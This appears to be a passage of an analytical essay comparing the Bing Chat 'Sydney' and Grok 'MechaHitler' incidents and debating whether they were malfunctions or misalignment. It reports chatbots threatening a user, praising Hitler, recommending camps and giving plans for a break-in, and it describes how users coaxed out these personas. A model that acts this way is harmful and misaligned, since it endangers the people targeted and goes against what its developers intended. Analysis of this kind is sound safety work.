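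xAI's version does not clear its model either. In the summary at the head of its thread, which *groks instructies* reproduces, the company wrote that the old code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts". A drug can make a patient susceptible to infection by suppressing an immune response, and xAI's account has the same form, because the added lines suppressed refusals that Grok would otherwise have made. The company did not report how strong those refusals had been before.

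### Inside or outside the model

Microsoft blamed how its model handled long conversations, but its first repair, a cap on the number of turns, was made outside the model. xAI was more consistent, since it blamed causes outside its model and made its repairs there.

Within a day of that thread, however, Musk gave a different explanation. In a post of 12 July, reproduced by Maginative (2025), he complained that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both a left-wing caricature and MechaHitler. He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". A foundation model is the large network that a company trains before adapting it to particular products. Musk promised that xAI's next one, V7, would be much better.

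Both statements may be true, since xAI was explaining what changed on the night of 7 July and Musk was explaining why good prompts were hard to write. But if Musk was right, xAI's phrase "independent of the underlying language model" cannot mean that the model played no part. Hours of rewriting the prompt had moved the same model between two extremes, so it must have been capable of both.

Musk's post is not an engineering report, and he had a new model to promote. He had also held this opinion before the breakdown. Axios reported in June 2025 that he wanted to retrain Grok on corrected data because there was "far too much garbage" in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data. His July post may have repeated that complaint with a new example.

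### What outsiders could check

Microsoft introduced the two causes it gave with "We believe", whereas xAI wrote that it had "discovered the root cause". Microsoft's caution was appropriate because it published no counts, example conversations or metaprompt.

Testers had only two days to try to reproduce the problem by asking Bing Chat 15 or more questions before Microsoft capped chats at five turns. By the time Microsoft allowed long chats again, it had changed the chatbot's rules and some of its models. The cap was a sensible precaution, but once it was in place, nobody outside the company could test Microsoft's explanation on the original system.

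xAI published far more. Because it gave the hour of the update, outsiders could notice that some antisemitic replies came before it. Because it published the instructions, Dubiński and colleagues could try two of the three lines it blamed on a model from another company. Nobody could catch Microsoft out in the same way, since it claimed only that bad replies could occur in long sessions, and a couple of examples would bear that out. Outsiders found more gaps in xAI's account partly because xAI had given them more to check.

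xAI did not publish the results of its ablations or the rest of the text in Grok's context. It is also somewhat uncertain which model wrote the posts. Czopek reported that the account was running Grok 3 on 8 July. *MechaHitler*, a video reconstruction by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, mentions "decent evidence" that xAI had quietly introduced a reasoning model over the preceding weekend and that this model wrote the posts. The video doesn't present the evidence, so the claim needs confirmation. If it is correct, the model following the old instructions had been in public use for only a few days, which would help explain both the weekend replies and why the same instructions had apparently caused no such trouble before.

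In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), members of Congress asked xAI for some of the missing information: which checks it had added after its May failure, whether it had followed a different process for the 4 July update, and whether its pre-release tests had shown any warning signs. Answers would help show whether the model had always been fragile or a recent change had made it worse.

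Checking was no easier with Grok 4, which xAI released without a safety report. A researcher named Marks told Fortune (2025) that the model was already showing worrying behaviour that the company had not documented. According to 80,000 Hours, xAI published a report in August, after tests that included work with the British government. The report came too late to help anyone judge the July release, and it covered a model that xAI had launched after the Hitler posts.

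### A faulty part that xAI replaced

The case for calling Grok's breakdown a malfunction is straightforward. An update loaded instructions that engineers had retired, and after xAI deleted them, the company reported that the same threads no longer produced the same replies. Grok's private version, which did not receive the instructions, had behaved normally throughout. Engadget reported that Grok's account later called MechaHitler "a bug-induced nightmare we've exterminated".

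The best reply is that only the software around the network malfunctioned. The network received some text and continued it as it had been trained to. xAI's "core values" were supposed to keep Grok from producing such output, and fixing the software doesn't fix them.

The malfunction label fits Bing Chat less well. Microsoft reported no accidental update or wrong setting. As far as anyone knows, the chatbot was running as Microsoft had configured it, with its usual metaprompt and search results, when it told Marvin von Hagen that its rules mattered more than not harming him. Microsoft did write that long sessions could "confuse" the model, which describes a malfunction in the loose sense of unreliable performance, but confusion does not explain the threats.

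Arvind Narayanan suggested that Bing Chat's problem was closer to a faulty configuration. In *AI #1*, Mowshowitz quotes him telling the Associated Press that OpenAI had done a decent job of filtering ChatGPT's toxic replies, and that it was "utterly bizarre" for Microsoft to have removed those guardrails. He also called it disingenuous to treat Bing Chat's failures as "just a matter of tone". That criticism holds up, since making threats is not just a matter of tone. But Microsoft may never have had OpenAI's guardrails, and if its version of GPT-4 had received less post-training than ChatGPT's model, the weakness was in the model itself.

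### Behaviour that the developer did not want

Evan Hubinger called Bing Chat misaligned because it was behaving in ways Microsoft and OpenAI presumably did not want. By that standard, a chatbot can be misaligned without having a secret plan. He also argued that Bing Chat's hostility looked new or worse compared with ChatGPT's failures.

Some critics still thought the word misleading. They argued that a language model can write that its rules matter more than a user's safety without being about to harm anyone, and without having rules in the sense that a person does. Others replied that nobody has a principled way to tell empty text from text that reflects planning inside the network. Both points are fair, but Hubinger's standard applies either way, because Microsoft did not want its search engine to threaten people, whether or not any intent lay behind the threats.

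A bigger problem with the standard is that it covers too much. Microsoft also did not want Bing Chat to get the year wrong, but few people would call that misalignment. A narrower test is whether the model could have done better. Bing Chat may have been unable to get the date right, but it could easily have written a polite refusal instead of a threat. Its threats count as misalignment under this test, and so do Grok's recommendations of camps, since Grok could write refusals and sometimes did.

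Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, applied a similar standard to Grok. In posts that thezvi collected, he wrote that if somebody had predicted in 2005 that a company would *accidentally* make an AI proclaim itself MechaHitler, he would have thought them too pessimistic. He mocked the industry for training its models on trillions of words of unfiltered "sewage" to save what he put at 2 per cent of the cost. The accident alarmed him because he thought a developer that understood how to shape a model's character would not have produced such behavior by mistake.

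The best argument for calling Grok's breakdown a malfunction is that the mistake was in the prompt and xAI's private chatbot stayed normal. This shows that the instructions were necessary for the breakdown, but not that they were enough to cause it. Two of the lines xAI blamed had little effect on an ordinary GPT-4.1, at least when there was no hateful thread for it to match.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines misalignment much more narrowly, as harm that an AI system causes *knowing* that its developer did not intend it, for example by giving confident answers that it knows to be wrong. It classes harm that a user asks for as misuse, and harm that the system causes unknowingly as a mistake. The paper acknowledges that this definition covers only part of what other researchers mean by alignment.

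By these definitions, Grok's posts of 8 July fall into more than one category. The plans for breaking into Will Stancil's house look like misuse, because users asked for them. The Steinberg replies could be misalignment if Grok had any working representation of what xAI would accept, or a mistake if it didn't. None of the eleven added lines instructed it to avoid hatred. Bing Chat is a slightly better candidate for knowing misalignment, because its metaprompt instructed it to be positive and included rules for handling harmful requests. But the presence of a rule in the context is weak evidence of knowledge, and nobody has published research on either model's internals.

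### Acting out a story

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, took a middle position on Bing Chat in February 2023. His best guess was that it was acting out a kind of story it had seen before. He contrasted this with the danger he had been writing about, a system that develops goals of its own during ambitious training by trial and error. He thought the chatbot posed no risk of global catastrophe and that its manner might be easy to correct with the kind of training that makes chatbots polite, though such a fix could give false reassurance.

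His view fits Grok at least as well. 80,000 Hours notes that early on 8 July Grok praised Hitler when baited, then called him a genocidal monster when asked to follow up. A model playing whatever part each message suggested would often contradict itself within one thread, but a system pursuing a Nazi goal would have had little reason to.

Karnofsky himself pointed out that a chatbot acting out a story could also be dangerous, and Shanahan and colleagues gave a similar warning about role play. This is the best reason not to find his reading comforting, because a chatbot that could act on its words would do the same harm whether or not it was playing a part.

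His reading also leaves Bing Chat with a tendency that its developer did not want. It denies that the model had aims of its own, but not that it readily took the villain's part when a user asked an awkward question. That tendency is misalignment by Hubinger's standard but probably not by Google DeepMind's. Karnofsky and Hubinger can therefore agree about what happened and still use different words for it.

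### Did Grok do what its owner wanted?

Several critics thought both labels understated Musk's responsibility. Jezebel's *Grok’s Nazi Turn Was a Feature, Not a Bug* called the posts symptoms of an "ideological rot" at the heart of his vision of the internet. Techdirt's *Grok Becomes ‘MechaHitler,’ Twitter Becomes X* said he tweaked Grok until it presented itself as MechaHitler, and argued that users should choose their own values and filters instead of having an owner's worldview imposed through system prompts. James Medlock, an X user, joked that the episode looked like a success for alignment, "given Elon's posts".

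Good evidence supports part of this. xAI deliberately moved many of Grok's answers to the right by editing its prompt. Axios reported that when Musk asked for "politically incorrect" training material, the suggestions he received included Holocaust denial.

Yudkowsky replied to Medlock that the Hitler posts served neither Musk's interests nor his intentions. They made the campaign against "woke" AI look bad, alienated powerful people, and led X to stop Grok from posting. Mowshowitz agreed, although he expected to find what Musk really wanted "rather vile". Musk's complaint of 12 July supports their view, since he was still trying to get rid of MechaHitler after the old instructions were gone.

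Musk wanted a chatbot well to the right of its competitors, and for 16 hours Grok went far beyond that. A developer who pushes a model hard in one direction and overshoots did not intend the result but took the risk of it. The same may be true of Microsoft. Nobody accuses it of wanting Bing Chat to threaten users, but it reportedly launched the chatbot despite a warning from OpenAI.

### Does a persona that needs a trigger belong to the model?

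A persona that appears only under special conditions can still be a disposition of the model, just as a glass is fragile even when nothing has struck it. So the fact that Sydney and MechaHitler needed triggers doesn't show that they were never really part of the models.

This makes it too easy to call a model misaligned, because almost any language model will write as a Nazi if someone asks insistently enough. People call a glass fragile when it breaks at knocks that ordinary cups survive. The equivalent questions for a chatbot are how unusual the trigger was and how much of the bad content the trigger supplied.

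On 8 July, according to 80,000 Hours, some users got Grok to join a relay in which each person posts one letter of a racial slur. Because the users chose the word, the episode shows little more than a failure to refuse. In the Steinberg thread, however, a user asked for a historical figure, and Grok itself chose Hitler and explained why. Similarly, von Hagen's friendly question to Bing Chat raised the subject of harm, but Bing Chat came up with the threat itself.

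Ben Thompson, by contrast, needed skill and persistence to reach Sydney. Mowshowitz quotes him comparing her to a video game in which the player dies often and starts again. Thompson had to learn how to unlock the character, and the chatbot tended to revert to its ordinary manner when it ran a web search. Hubinger's critics could cite this as evidence that users created her. But the character Thompson worked to reach resembled the one others met by accident, so the model must have been more likely to play her than the many other characters it could have played.

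Grok's trigger was partly ordinary. Provocative threads are routine for a chatbot on X, and only the added instructions were unusual. 80,000 Hours compares Grok's replies in Poland before and after the update, which took effect there at about eight on a Tuesday morning. The day before, Grok had answered political questions neutrally, even when users became provocative. That Tuesday, it answered a question about the politician Roman Giertych with an obscenity and called him "a sly operator". These are selected examples, but they show Grok responding differently to the same kind of user from one day to the next.

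Whether the old lines revealed a disposition or created one therefore depends on whether the disposition belongs to the product or the network. The update changed the dispositions of the whole product. Unless xAI replaced the model in the meantime, the network stayed the same and was, in the words of 80,000 Hours, being asked to show "different sides of its personality". In that case, it already had a tendency on 6 July to praise Hitler under those instructions.

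### Can it be both?

Some widely used classifications of AI risks treat misalignment as a kind of failure, so the labels "malfunction" and "misalignment" overlap. According to summaries by the policy institute IISD and the security association ASIS, the International AI Safety Report, which experts write for governments, counts both ordinary unreliability and a possible loss of control over AI systems as malfunctions. *The AI risk repository* (2024), an MIT database, similarly has a category called "safety, failures & limitations" that includes AI systems that pursue their own goals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates misuse from misalignment by who is responsible, but acknowledges that many real cases combine several causes or are hard to classify.

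Even with the narrower meanings, a malfunction in one part of a system can expose misalignment in another. This most likely happened with Grok, when the software mistakenly loaded old instructions and a model with weak resistance to such instructions wrote the posts. The model's weak resistance is less certain, because nobody has tested a competitor's model with all the old instructions and the original threads. Bing Chat's breakdown looks like misalignment, at least in Hubinger's sense, with no known malfunction behind it. That judgement rests mainly on the breakdowns in short conversations, which a 15-turn cap would not have prevented.

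Using only one label can lead engineers to stop too early. A team that treats Grok's breakdown purely as a malfunction will delete the stray update and stop investigating, while a team that treats it purely as misalignment may retrain the model and leave open the route that let untested text reach the prompt. The repairs xAI listed in its thread all concerned the instructions, the software and the testing. Musk separately promised a better-trained model.
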